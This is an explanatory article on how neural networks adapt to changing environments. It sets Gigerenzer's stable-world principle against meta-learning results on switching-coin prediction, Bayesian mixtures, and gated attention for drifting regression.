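# In-context learning and test-time adaptation in changing environments

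## Stable worlds, changing worlds and learning to adapt

In-context learning and test-time adaptation are two ways for a machine-learning model to adjust to new circumstances after training. The models discussed here are neural networks, large formulas with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the network's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the training data. The weights normally stay fixed after that, including during in-context learning, when the network learns a new task from the examples or history in its input. Test-time adaptation continues to change some of the weights, using the data the model receives in use.

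In-context learning and test-time adaptation would be most useful where the process behind the data changes over time, which statisticians call nonstationarity. For example, customers' tastes shift, new strains of flu arrive, and thieves find new ways to use stolen cards. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, director emeritus at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, argues that complex algorithms need a stable world, and that simple rules often do as well or better in an unstable one. But research on neural networks suggests that a network trained in many different environments may have learned how to adapt, and so may not need any one of them to remain stable.

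### The stable-world principle

In *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer (2023) restates the stable-world principle from his 2022 book *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*. According to this principle, complex algorithms work best in "well-defined, stable situations" with large amounts of data, whereas human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty, whether data are plentiful or scarce. He classes chess and Go as stable, and the prediction of human behaviour, such as which offenders will commit another crime, as uncertain. For such predictions, simple algorithms that use a few cues typically match complex ones and need less data.

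Uncertainty has a narrower meaning in this literature than in everyday speech. Under risk, as in a lottery, the decision-maker knows all possible future states, their consequences and their probabilities. Under uncertainty, the list of states is incomplete or changes unexpectedly, and Gigerenzer holds that no probability distribution over it is meaningful, not even a subjective one. Nobody can then work out an optimal answer, so Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, recommend heuristics, which are simple rules that ignore some of the available information and are meant to be robust rather than optimal.

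The principle combines two conditions, that a world is stable and that it is well defined, but a world can meet one without the other. A coin that switches between two known biases at random moments is unstable but well defined, since anyone can write down the probabilities. *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making*, a 2025 paper on medical AI, lists the conditions separately, first an environment that "does not evolve unexpectedly" and then a structured task with a single best solution. Gigerenzer's strongest claim concerns worlds that meet neither condition. Many experiments on networks and change use worlds that are unstable but well defined, because an experimenter had to program the changes, so success in them is limited evidence against his claim.

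In an interview about the book with the company Fractal, Gigerenzer said he saw no evidence that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, does better under uncertainty than the simple rules people use. He advised readers not to use current AI for uncertain problems at all. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, do not seem to have changed his mind. His 2023 article describes OpenAI's GPT-4 as "basically counting what passages of words follow other passages", and the notes to El Podcast's *Why AI Still Loses to Humans* quote him as saying that AI "works well where tomorrow is like yesterday". *Robust Decisions in Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Lenzen, 2025) also quotes the roboticist Mohan Sridharan, who leads a research group with Gigerenzer and two others, as calling AI methods "not designed for dynamic environments".

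A network that only counted what occurred in its training data could not adapt when the world changed. Experiments can determine whether trained networks are limited in this way.

### Why ignoring data can help

In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) treat every method of learning from data as a bet on the structure of the environment, and ask where a given rule will succeed and where it will fail. They call the fit between a rule and its environment ecological rationality. Gigerenzer's case for simple rules depends on this fit, and he does not claim that they are good in themselves.

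Gigerenzer gives the example of a parent who must choose where a child may play. There have been a dozen accidents from climbing trees and only one in the river, but yesterday a crocodile ate a neighbour's child in the river. Although the river is still safer by the long record, a parent who goes by yesterday's attack has good reason to think the river has changed. Relying on the latest event would probably be a mistake when choosing a car, because one neighbour's broken-down Volvo should hardly sway a buyer who has the record of several hundred cars. Going by the latest observation also worked for flu, where it predicted the weekly share of flu-related doctor visits with an average error of 9%, against 20% for Google's search-based system. In another test, however, a neural network was more accurate at three to four weeks ahead.

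Statistics explains how discarding information can improve a forecast. Imagine fitting the same model to many samples from one process. The average of all those fits may miss the truth, and that gap is the bias. The individual fits also scatter around their own average, and the scatter is the variance. Then

total error = bias² + variance + noise,

where noise is the part that no model can predict. Gigerenzer and Brighton show the trade-off with 30 noisy temperature readings from an invented place whose true yearly pattern is a cubic curve. A quadratic curve cannot bend enough to match that pattern. It still predicts better than a polynomial of degree ten, which can match the pattern but bends to fit the noise as well.

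A heuristic that ignores some cues accepts bias to avoid variance. Ignoring old observations in a changing world does the opposite. It removes the bias towards a past state of the world but leaves a smaller sample, which increases variance. Change can also strengthen the case for ignoring cues, because however long the record, perhaps only the data since the last change describe the present, and flexible models tend to have the most variance when samples are small.

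It is less clear now than in 2009 how far this counts against very large networks. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Gigerenzer, reviews evidence that models with many more parameters than data points can have both low bias and low variance. As the number of parameters grows, prediction error first rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. So a large model does not necessarily overfit. The paper leaves open how well such models do in entirely new settings, which is what matters when the world changes.

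### Kinds of change

A process can change abruptly, at a moment that statisticians call a changepoint, or it can drift, changing by degrees. It can also return to an earlier condition. *When to Retrain (2026)*, a study of when to refit models already in use, offers an everyday example of each: a fraud pattern that changes overnight, user preferences that shift over weeks, and the alternation of weekdays and weekends. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection (2026)* divides gradual change further. In some cases the old and new processes coexist for a while and the new one becomes steadily more common; in others the process passes slowly through intermediate states. (Both papers use "drift" for every kind of change, overnight changes included. The narrower sense, gradual change only, keeps it distinct from a changepoint.)

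Each kind calls for a different treatment of old data. After a changepoint, all earlier data become suspect at once, and the hard part is noticing that the change has happened. Under drift, data become outdated gradually. When conditions recur, last winter's figures may be a better guide to this winter than last month's, but a rule that trusts only recent data will have discarded them. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of agents that learn by trial and error from the history in their input, makes the general point that age alone does not determine whether an observation is still valid. The survey also separates changes that an agent can observe directly from changes it must infer. Someone told that the coin has changed faces a much easier problem than someone who must infer it from the flips.

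### Recency weighting and the forgetting factor

Recency weighting gives recent observations more influence than old ones. The usual way is to multiply the weight of every past observation, at each step, by a number λ between 0 and 1, the forgetting factor. The latest observation then has weight 1, the one before it λ, the one before that λ², and so on, and the estimate is the weighted average. Once the record is long, the calculation fits on one line:

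new estimate = λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × latest observation.

Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and then, without notice, 25% of the time. Ten flips after the change, the expected count is 37.5 heads from before it and 2.5 from after it, so plain counting gives an estimate of 40/60, or about 0.67. A weighted average with λ = 0.9 gives the 50 old flips 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the total weight and the ten new ones 65%, so its expected estimate is 0.35 × 0.75 + 0.65 × 0.25, or about 0.42. The weighted average starts to favour tails about seven flips after the change, while plain counting takes about 50.

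Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, give two measures of the effective length of an exponentially fading average. The first, 1/(1 − λ), is its memory horizon or effective window, which is 10 flips for λ = 0.9. The second, (1 + λ)/(1 − λ), determines how noisy the estimate is. Here it equals 19, so the estimate varies about as much as a plain average of 19 flips. An alternative is a sliding window, which weights the last W observations equally and drops the rest. It has to store those observations, and its estimate can jump when an unusual stretch leaves the window. Exponential fading stores no past observations, and its estimate changes smoothly.

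A short window makes the estimate less accurate when nothing is changing. The table shows the same coin under different values of λ. "Typical error" is the root-mean-square distance between the estimate and the coin's true probability of heads, so it includes error from both stale data and chance.

| Rule | Effective window | Expected estimate ten flips after the change | Typical error just before the change | Typical error ten flips after |
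|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain counting (λ = 1) | all flips | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| λ = 0.98 | 50 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| λ = 0.9 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| λ = 0.8 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| λ = 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Last observation only (λ = 0) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Setting λ = 0 gives the rule "use only the last observation". This rule works poorly for a coin, because a single flip is nearly all noise and the estimate is always 0 or 1. It predicts the next flip correctly 62.5% of the time both before and after the change, while someone who knew the current bias would be right 75% of the time. In a small example of ecological rationality, the same rule did very well on weekly flu figures, presumably because each figure already averages over a great many patients and so contains far less noise.

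The best λ depends on how often the coin changes and by how much, and someone has to choose it. With a fixed λ, the forecaster also forgets at the same rate whether the coin is stable or changing. A better forecaster would remember more while the coin looked steady and forget quickly once the flips stopped matching its predictions.

### Adapting with fixed weights and with changing ones

Meta-learning leaves that choice to training. A task is one particular environment or rule, such as a single coin with its own pattern of changes. In meta-learning, the network trains on many tasks that the experimenter draws from a task distribution, which specifies how likely each task and pattern of change is. The network succeeds by learning each new task quickly and gains little from memorising any single one.

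The term describes how a network came to be able to adapt, and leaves open what happens to its weights afterwards. Run and Ding set out the two possibilities in formulas. Write θ for the weights, x for the current input and C for the context, meaning the examples or history that come with it. A network that learns in context computes

prediction = f(x, C; θ), with θ fixed,

so that only C can make its answer to the same x change. Much of this work uses transformers, the type of network behind large language models, which draw on all the earlier items in the context when they predict the next. Under the other possibility the weights move:

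θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ; recent data),

where L is the loss, ∇L the direction in which it rises fastest, and η the size of the step. The network then predicts with θ′. Test-time training belongs here, and researchers who work on image classifiers call it test-time adaptation. Some meta-learning uses this route too, preparing a network so that a few such steps go a long way.

A network with frozen weights can still learn from its inputs, because the weights can encode a procedure for doing so. Similarly, a spreadsheet that computes a recency-weighted average has fixed formulas, but its result changes with the data. In *Learning to Adapt*, Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026) study a transformer variant with gates that control the influence of past inputs, and describe the effect as a "learnable recency bias". Training sets the rate of forgetting, which a statistician would otherwise choose by hand.

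### The counter-argument, step by step

The reply to Gigerenzer runs as follows.

1. Training covers many environments, including some that change.
2. No fixed prediction suits them all, so a network can reach a low loss only by inferring from the context which environment it is in now.
3. A network that has reached a low loss therefore contains, in its frozen weights, a procedure for adapting.
4. Such a network copes with change as a good heuristic does, even in an environment it has not met before.

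Two coins illustrate step 2. Suppose one shows heads 75% of the time and the other 25%, and training uses each equally often. For a network that ignores earlier flips, the best prediction is 50%, which gives a cross-entropy loss of 1 bit per flip. If the network could identify the coin, its average loss would fall to about 0.81 bits. The flips in the context are the only evidence of which coin is in use, and the best way to use them is a form of Bayesian inference.

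There is some theory for step 3. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning (2025)* studies bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards it has to discover. It proves that a transformer learning in context can match the best rate of regret any method can guarantee when rewards change, where regret is the extra loss compared with always knowing the best option. For bounded changes, this regret is of order T^(2/3) over T rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. LinUCB, a standard algorithm that assumes the rewards stay the same, can have regret that grows in proportion to T, so its average loss per round may not shrink towards zero. The transformer's guarantee holds only under conditions on the diversity of the training data and the size of the model, so it depends on step 1. There is still little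 theory for changing environments, and *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change (2026)* observes that nearly all theory of in-context learning assumes a context drawn from one unchanging task.

Step 4 is the doubtful one, because the first three steps concern environments like those in training, and a low average loss is little evidence of how well a procedure will do in environments that were rare or absent there. A simple heuristic is robust because it assumes so little, while a trained procedure might perform well because it assumes only the kinds of change it was trained on. Run and Ding note that the existing guarantees usually rely on a stable family of tasks, so training on many worlds may only move the assumption of stability from the individual world to the family.

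Different experiments test different steps. A coin whose bias switches tests steps 2 and 3 most cleanly, because researchers can calculate the best possible prediction and compare the network's output with it. Regression with a rule that drifts or changes abruptly tests step 3 on something harder than a single probability. Agents whose rewards or surroundings change also test step 3, in settings where the model's own choices affect what it observes. Showing language models a changing coin tests step 1, since general text would have to supply the variety that a purpose-built training set includes by design. For the comparison in step 4, researchers study whether training learners with limited resources produces simple heuristics without building them in.

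How far step 4 holds is in question whenever the test differs from the training, as with regression tasks that researchers deliberately left out of training, tables of data that change over time, and puzzles and games unlike the training examples. Some image classifiers keep training on the test data as it arrives, and some language models update their weights as they read. Both replace the frozen procedure of step 3 with further training, so researchers can use them to test whether step 4 then holds better.

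## A coin whose bias changes without notice

In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), Genewein, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind trained neural networks to predict the flips of a coin whose bias changes. Before each flip, the networks output a probability of heads based on the previous flips. The coin keeps one bias for a stretch of flips, called a segment, and then takes a new bias at a changepoint. Nothing marks the changepoints, so the flips are the only evidence that the bias has changed.

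### Why training favours the Bayesian mixture

The training loop has three steps:

1. Draw a task τ from the task distribution. Here a task is a set of changepoints together with a bias for each segment.
2. Generate a sequence of flips from that task.
3. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce the network's log loss on the sequence, then return to step 1.

The log loss on a flip is −log₂ of the probability that the network assigned to the actual outcome. When the coin lands heads, the loss is 0.42 bits if the network assigned heads a probability of 75%, and 2 bits if it assigned 25%. The loss on a whole sequence x is −log₂ ρ(x), where ρ(x) is the product of the probabilities that the network assigned to each outcome in turn.

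The network never receives τ, only the flips. Averaged over tasks, the probability that training produces the sequence x is

ξ(x) = Σ ψ(τ) τ(x),

where ψ(τ) is the probability of drawing task τ, τ(x) is the probability that this task produces x, and the sum runs over all tasks. The distribution ξ is the Bayesian mixture. The expected extra loss of any predictor ρ, compared with the mixture, is

E[−log ρ(x) + log ξ(x)] = E[log (ξ(x)/ρ(x))] = D(ξ‖ρ) ≥ 0,

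where the expectation is over sequences from ξ. The quantity D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It cannot be negative, because the logarithm curves downwards: the average of log(ρ/ξ) is at most the log of the average of ρ/ξ. That average is the sum of ρ(x) over possible sequences, which is at most 1, and the log of 1 is 0. The divergence is zero only if ρ and ξ agree on every sequence. The mixture is therefore the unique best predictor for the training distribution, and anything that lowers the expected loss brings the network closer to it, as D measures closeness.

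Although the mixture is an average over tasks, its predictions depend on the flips so far. Its probability for the next flip is ξ(the flips so far plus the next one) divided by ξ(the flips so far), and this ratio gives more weight to the tasks that assigned the past flips a higher probability. For the same two unchanging coins, which land heads 75% and 25% of the time, the first coin has a weight of 0.75²/(0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.9 after two heads, so the mixture's prediction is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 70% heads.

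A network can arrive at this 70% without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. Among training sequences that begin with two heads, nine in ten come from the first coin and 70% continue with a third head, so the right answer is a frequency in the training data. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument in general form. Sampling a task and then a sequence from it already filters the data according to Bayes' rule, which turns a hard inference problem into curve fitting.

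The result describes the best possible predictor. A real network matches it only if some setting of its weights reproduces the mixture (realizability) and training finds that setting (convergence). Ortega and colleagues call convergence "a very strong assumption", since it depends on the network's design, its memory and the difficulty of the tasks.

A network of any size needs memory to approximate the mixture's predictions. Without memory, it can give a different probability at each position in the sequence, but that probability cannot depend on earlier flips. With the two coins above, the mixture's prediction approaches 75% for the first coin and 25% for the second, and no single probability is close to both. Genewein and colleagues prove that memory is necessary for any set of tasks that contains two such different processes. They note that the argument extends to predictors with a fixed,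 finite memory of recent flips, although a longer memory should allow a better approximation.

### Earlier tests on tasks that do not change

For a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, a predictor needs to remember only how many heads and how many tails it has seen, so the order of the flips should not affect its state. Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM on such coins. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and carries a memory forward. When they plotted the network's memory in two dimensions, the states formed almost the same grid that the theory predicts, with different orders of the same flips leading to the same point.

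In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) followed with a systematic comparison of trained networks and optimal agents. They trained ten LSTMs on each of ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, all simple enough to have a known optimal solution. The trained networks' behaviour was "virtually indistinguishable" from the optimum. They also compared internal workings by training a further network to translate between the LSTM's memory and the optimal agent's. Translation from the LSTM to the optimal agent worked very well, but the reverse was less accurate in some tasks, probably because the LSTM kept separate records of sequences that differed only in order.

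Each of these episodes lasted 20 steps, and the task stayed the same throughout. The experimenters reset the network's memory between episodes, which effectively signaled when the task had changed. Genewein and colleagues removed that signal. In their setting, the order of the flips also matters, because two heads followed by a tail suggest a different current bias from a tail followed by two heads.

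### Algorithms for comparison

Genewein and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is a predictor's log loss minus the log loss of a predictor that knows the coin's true bias at every flip. If the bias has just changed from 75% to 25% heads and a predictor still gives heads a 75% chance, its expected regret is 0.79 bits per flip. They add up the regret over the sequence and compare the networks with three algorithms, which all build on a simpler one, the KT estimator.

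The KT estimator, named after Krichevsky and Trofimov, is plain counting with a small correction. After n flips, the probability of heads is

(number of heads + ½) / (n + 1).

The Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator is the Bayesian mixture for a coin with a fixed bias drawn from Beta(½, ½), a distribution that favours lopsided coins. About 41% of coins drawn from it have at least a 90% chance of landing on one particular side. Like any estimator that weights all past flips equally, KT adapts slowly after the bias changes.

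The KT oracle receives the changepoints and resets its counts at each one. No real forecaster has this information, so the oracle shows how well a predictor could do if it detected every change immediately. It still has some regret because it has to learn each new bias from scratch. On the first flip of a segment, it can only predict 50%, which adds about 0.44 bits of regret on average.

Partition tree weighting (PTW) has to infer the changepoints. Veness, White and colleagues designed it in *Partition Tree Weighting* (2012) to average over many ways of cutting a sequence into segments, using a simple predictor such as KT within each segment. It assumes that the coin changes at the midpoint of the sequence with probability ½. If it does, each half has a change at its own midpoint with probability ½, and so on down to single flips.

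With a sequence of only two flips, the calculation fits on a few lines. Either both flips come from one coin, or the coin changes between them. KT gives the first head ½ and the second ¾, so the probability of two heads from one coin is ½ × ¾ = 3/8. If the coin changes, the second flip is a fresh start, and the probability is ½ × ½ = 1/4. PTW averages the two cases:

½ × 3/8 + ½ × 1/4 = 5/16.

The probability of a first head is ½ in either case. After one head, PTW therefore gives another head a probability of (5/16)/(1/2) = 0.625, while KT gives 0.75. PTW's probability is lower only because it allows for a change in the bias.

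For longer sequences, the same rule applies repeatedly. The probability PTW assigns to four flips is half the probability KT assigns to all four, plus half the product of the probabilities PTW assigns to the first two and to the last two. The table shows how this affects the probability of heads on the next flip.

| Flips so far | KT | PTW, for a sequence of four |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.75 | 0.69 |
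| Heads, heads | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Heads, heads, tails | 0.63 | 0.45 |

A single tail in the third position is enough for PTW to favour tails, because it comes just after the midpoint, where a change was likely. The weight on a midpoint change jumps from 0.45 to 0.71. A fixed forgetting factor λ does not allow for such a jump.

The number of possible segmentations in PTW's class grows from 5 for four flips to 458,330 for 32. The halving rule makes the sum over them manageable, since the work per flip grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length.

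LIN, which Willems published in 1996, averages over every possible segmentation, including those with changes at points that PTW's segmentations seldom include. In LIN's prior, the chance of a change falls as a segment gets older, from ½ after the segment's first flip to 1/20 after its tenth. LIN's running time grows with the square of the sequence length, which makes it slow. PTW and LIN are each optimal if and only if changes follow their own assumptions.

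### Results on the training distribution

Genewein and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 256 flips and drew the bias of each segment from Beta(½, ½). They used four distributions of changepoints: the PTW prior, the LIN prior, segments of equal length, and segments of random length, uniform between 1 and 256. Under the PTW prior, half of all sequences contain no change, but the average is four changes, so some sequences contain many.

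The networks were a simple recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM, versions of both with a stack for storage, and a 16-layer transformer. The team trained ten copies of each from different random starting weights and measured their average regret on 10,000 new sequences.

When the test sequences came from the training distribution, the best copy of every network type was close to optimal, except that the simple RNN had a slightly larger error on PTW sequences. The typical copies showed some differences in how reliably training succeeded. On LIN sequences, every network from every starting point matched LIN almost exactly. When segments had a constant length, the networks learned when the changes would come without being told, and did as well as the KT oracle.

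For random segment lengths, the team had no exact Bayesian algorithm to compare with. Networks trained on these sequences had lower regret than LIN, a strong substitute. This is the most useful result for anyone who wants to apply the method, because training required only a program that could generate examples, and nobody had to derive the best way to predict them.

The evidence for steps 2 and 3 of the reply to Gigerenzer is about as strong as an experiment can provide. A network with frozen weights can detect an unannounced change and respond nearly as well as possible, without needing to forget at a constant rate or have someone choose λ for it.

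### When the changes follow another pattern

A network trained on PTW sequences should learn to predict changes where the PTW prior makes them likely. To test this, Genewein and colleagues ran networks trained on PTW or LIN sequences on sequences with random segment lengths. The networks predicted less well, as the theory implies, because a mixture is optimal only for its own task distribution. The LIN-trained networks still closely matched LIN. The PTW-trained networks were slightly more robust than PTW, and the network types that had matched PTW best in the earlier test seemed to worsen most.

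That pattern resembles the bias-variance trade-off behind simple heuristics. A well-trained network learns, among other things, assumptions about when change happens. The better it learns them, the worse it predicts when they are false, whereas a network that copies PTW imperfectly relies less on PTW's assumptions about timing. The evidence for this is modest, though, because it comes from comparing five types of network on a few distributions.

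Longer sequences had a similar effect. The team tested networks trained on 256 flips on 1,000 sequences of up to 4,096 flips. Regret relative to PTW rose for every type of network, although none failed completely, and the LSTM and its stack version performed best. In one example, a sequence of 512 flips with no change, the LSTM's regret grew most around flip 128, the most likely changepoint in its training data, and again around flip 384. At those points its predictions shifted as if the coin's bias had changed, although the flips showed no sign of this. The transformer performed poorly from flip 256 onwards, in positions that were absent from its training data.

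Some of that decline reflects a change in the task distribution as well as in sequence length. For 512 flips, the PTW prior puts the most likely changepoint at 256, which is where the training sequences ended. Results from networks trained on only 32 flips support this explanation. They did worse than networks trained at each test length, on shorter sequences as well as longer ones, and difficulty with long inputs would not explain the worse results on shorter sequences.

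The mismatch is more extreme if training contains no changes at all. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained transformers on sequences in which each symbol stood for a pair. Each half of the pair followed its own table of transition probabilities, which stayed the same throughout a training sequence. In the test, the researchers replaced one or both tables after 256 symbols. The Bayesian predictor for the training distribution gives no weight to such a change, so it keeps combining evidence from the old and new tables. From its behaviour, they predicted that replacing both tables would add 0.345 bits of regret per symbol at the 1,024-symbol mark, twice the increase from replacing one; the transformer's increase for both was 0.350 bits.

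The transformer had learned to infer an unknown process from its context, but after the process changed, its error matched that of a predictor that assumes the process is fixed. Similarly, a network that learns KT from coins with fixed biases would need dozens of flips to recover from a change in bias. Learning this kind of adaptation therefore requires some training tasks that themselves change, not just a variety of tasks.

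### What binary data can establish

On most real data, researchers can show that one network predicts better than another, but not how much room for improvement remains. For coins the optimum is known, so networks can be compared with it very precisely. Feder and Urbanke trained one transformer on coins with a bias of either 20% or 80%, and another on coins with any bias, then tested both on the 20% and 80% coins. Over 256 predictions, the specialised network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the other network's. The difference between the corresponding Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits.

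Binary data also make changes hard to detect, because one flip contains little information about the coin's current bias. In richer data, a single observation may be enough to identify its source, as when one frame of a video game identifies the game. In this respect, a coin is a harder test of adaptation than many realistic problems.

In other respects this problem is much easier, because each segment has only one unknown number and the network can practise on as many sequences as the experimenter generates. Genewein and colleagues expect their result to extend to more complicated segments but call this speculative. The work on pairs of symbols gives some support, with the caveat that the network must be able to represent the optimal predictor and training must converge to it. Feder and Urbanke hid which symbols shared a component, so the network had to work this out afresh in each sequence.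 Two-layer transformers then had a regret of about 0.14 bits after 1,024 symbols, no better than a Bayesian predictor that ignored the structure. Eight-layer models with more training reached 0.040 bits, against an optimum of 0.038. A network that is too small or has trained too little can therefore fall well short of the mixture, and researchers might not notice if they don't know the optimum.

The experiment shows that a complex learned model can do well in an unstable world. But that world was well defined, and the networks could learn its probabilities from repeated examples in the training data, so the experiment did not involve uncertainty in Gigerenzer's sense. The networks also lack the mathematical guarantees that limit how badly PTW and LIN, the algorithms they imitate, can do.

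### Language as a hidden source

Nobody trains a large language model on a list of tasks in the way described here. It learns to predict the next word of ordinary text, and yet it can pick up a new task from a few examples. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that documents play the part of tasks. Each document has a hidden "concept", such as the format of a short biography, and a model that infers the concept predicts the rest of the document better. A prompt with several examples works because the examples share a concept:

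p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt),

with the sum over all concepts. This is again a Bayesian mixture. As examples accumulate, the weight of each wrong concept shrinks exponentially, provided that the evidence within an example outweighs the confusion caused by joining examples together. (Biographies do not normally jump from one person's nationality to the next person's name, as a list of examples does.) The proof also requires that the prompt's concept was among those in the training text.

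Xie and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial language with five concepts and about 10 million tokens of text. Transformers and LSTMs trained on this text learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more and longer examples. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept, or when it contained every possible transition between words but no consistent concepts. It also failed when prompts came from five concepts that were not in the training text.

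The theory assumes that the concept stays the same throughout a document, so it covers identifying the concept but not detecting a change partway through. Genewein and colleagues regard real text as closer to their switching coin, because documents often change topic without warning. They also point out that Xie's team did not compare its networks with a known optimal algorithm. Later work has made such comparisons for purpose-trained transformers. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), for instance, the predictions of a transformer trained on a mixture of task families stayed close to those of the mixture predictor and, with enough examples, approached those of a predictor given the right family.

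The evidence on large language models themselves is less favourable. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested models including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a property that every Bayesian predictor of an unchanging coin must have. After seeing 50 flips, the predictor should give the same probability of heads for flip 51 as for flip 100, because no new information arrives in between. They had each model continue the sequence many times and checked whether the average drifted. Most models passed over 25 generated flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more frequent over 100 flips, and all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve, even in shorter continuations. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

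Their test assumes that the order of the observations does not matter, which is true only if the coin's bias stays fixed. PTW would fail the test even though it is exactly Bayesian. After one head in a sequence of four, PTW gives heads a probability of 0.69 on the second flip but 0.63 on the third, because by then the coin has had another chance to change. A language model trained on text full of unannounced changes might drift for the same reason, or because errors build up as it reads its own output. The test cannot distinguish these two causes, so it counts against the view that language models treat a list of flips as coming from one fixed coin, but not against every Bayesian account of their behavior.

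## Regression when the rule drifts or breaks

Each segment in the coin experiments had one unknown number, but regression tasks usually have more. The learner sees pairs, each with an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and an output y. It must then predict y for a new input. The experiments below mostly use linear rules, y = ⟨w, x⟩, which multiply each number in x by its own coefficient in w and add up the results. The learner has to infer these coefficients, which are separate from the network's weights. The weights stay fixed while the network reads the pairs.

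If the coefficients drift, a network can do fairly well by giving old pairs less weight. After an abrupt break, it does better by estimating when the break occurred.

### Drift and gated linear attention

Qin and colleagues let the coefficients follow an autoregressive process, in which each value depends on the one before:

w_i = γw_(i−1) + e_i.

Here e_i is a random disturbance, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes the environment, unlike the forgetting factor λ, which describes the learner. Once the process has settled, coefficients k steps apart have correlation γ^k. With γ = 0.95, this correlation drops to about a half after 14 steps.

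The network uses gated linear attention, a simplified relative of the attention in standard transformers. For each item in the context it computes two lists of numbers, a key k_i and a value v_i, and adds their product to a memory S:

S_i = λS_(i−1) + v_i k_iᵀ.

(The T turns the key on its side, so the product is a table with one entry for every pairing of a number in v_i with a number in k_i.) To make a prediction, the network multiplies S by a query, a third list that it computes from the new input. Writing out the first steps shows what the memory contains:

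S₁ = v₁k₁ᵀ

S₂ = λv₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ

S₃ = λ²v₁k₁ᵀ + λv₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ

After n items, item i has weight λ^(n−i), as in a recency-weighted average. With λ = 1, all items have equal weight, and the result is ordinary linear attention.

For this task, the trained network in effect uses y_i as the value and x_i as the key. Its prediction is

ŷ = Σ λ^(n+1−i) y_i ⟨x_i, Mx_(n+1)⟩,

where the sum runs over the n examples and M is a matrix that training sets. An example has more influence if it is recent and if its input resembles the new one. Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues (2025), in *Gating is Weighting*, show that a formula of this kind amounts to one step of gradient descent. Imagine a learner that starts with every coefficient at zero and adjusts them once to reduce its squared error on the examples, with recent examples counting for more. The network gets the same answer just by reading the context.

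Qin and colleagues prove that, for a given λ, an idealised form of training reaches the best possible M. The idealisation assumes unlimited training prompts, infinitely small steps and a particular kind of starting point, although random starting points also worked in practice. They then derive the exact error. When the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, it is

error = d·D₄ − d·D₁² / ((d + 2)D₂ + D₃).

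The first term is the error from always answering zero, and λ has no effect on it. The second is the improvement from the context. D₁ measures how well the past coefficients, weighted by λ, agree with the current one. D₂ and D₃ measure how much the weighted sum varies, D₂ through single examples and D₃ through pairs of them. Setting λ = 1 gives the error of ungated attention, so we can use the same formula to compare gated and ungated attention.

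A gate with the best λ can never do worse than ungated attention, since λ = 1 is one of its options. It is harder to show that some λ below 1 is strictly better. Qin and colleagues do so only approximately, for tasks with many coefficients and either very small disturbances or a very long context. In both cases the error falls as λ rises towards γ and then increases again. In other cases they rely on experiments.

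Their experiments used ten coefficients and 100 examples per prompt. Putting these settings into the formula, with γ = 0.95, gives the following errors.

| Predictor | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Always answer zero | 1.03 |
| Ungated attention (λ = 1) | 0.98 |
| Gated attention, λ = 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Gated attention, λ = 0.9 | 0.67 |

Without the gate, 100 examples are almost useless because most of them reflect coefficients that have since drifted. The best λ here is about 0.9, which is lower than γ and gives an effective window of ten examples. Qin and colleagues warn that λ and γ need not be equal.

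They also report that the gated network had lower error than two standard adaptive filters, least mean squares and recursive least squares, which update their coefficient estimates after every observation. This is weak evidence for the network. At γ = 0.95, least mean squares had an error of 1.01, barely better than always predicting zero, and recursive least squares had an error of 0.89. Both filters ran at fixed settings, and recursive least squares used a forgetting factor of 0.98, equivalent to a window of 50 examples, which is far too long for this rate of drift. The network had also trained on ten million prompts from the same process, whereas each filter started from scratch on every sequence.

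The analysis uses the same λ for every example, and training adjusts M but not λ. Qin and colleagues tried a range of values to find good ones, so they still chose the rate of forgetting by hand, as a statistician would. Adding layers reduced the error further. The researchers suggest that a deep network can follow fast and slow changes at once, but they have no theory for this yet.

Qin and colleagues also tested the gate on language by replacing the attention in GPT-2 small, an early language model with about 117 million weights, with either gated or ungated linear attention. After brief further training on prompts with worked examples, the gated version with λ = 0.9 was more accurate at judging whether film reviews were positive. Gating also helped on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They attribute the gain to the nonstationarity of real data. But the examples in these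 prompts have no meaningful order in time, and what counts as a positive review does not change between the first example and the twentieth. The gate might help simply because it favors nearby words, which could be useful for reading English even if nothing is drifting.

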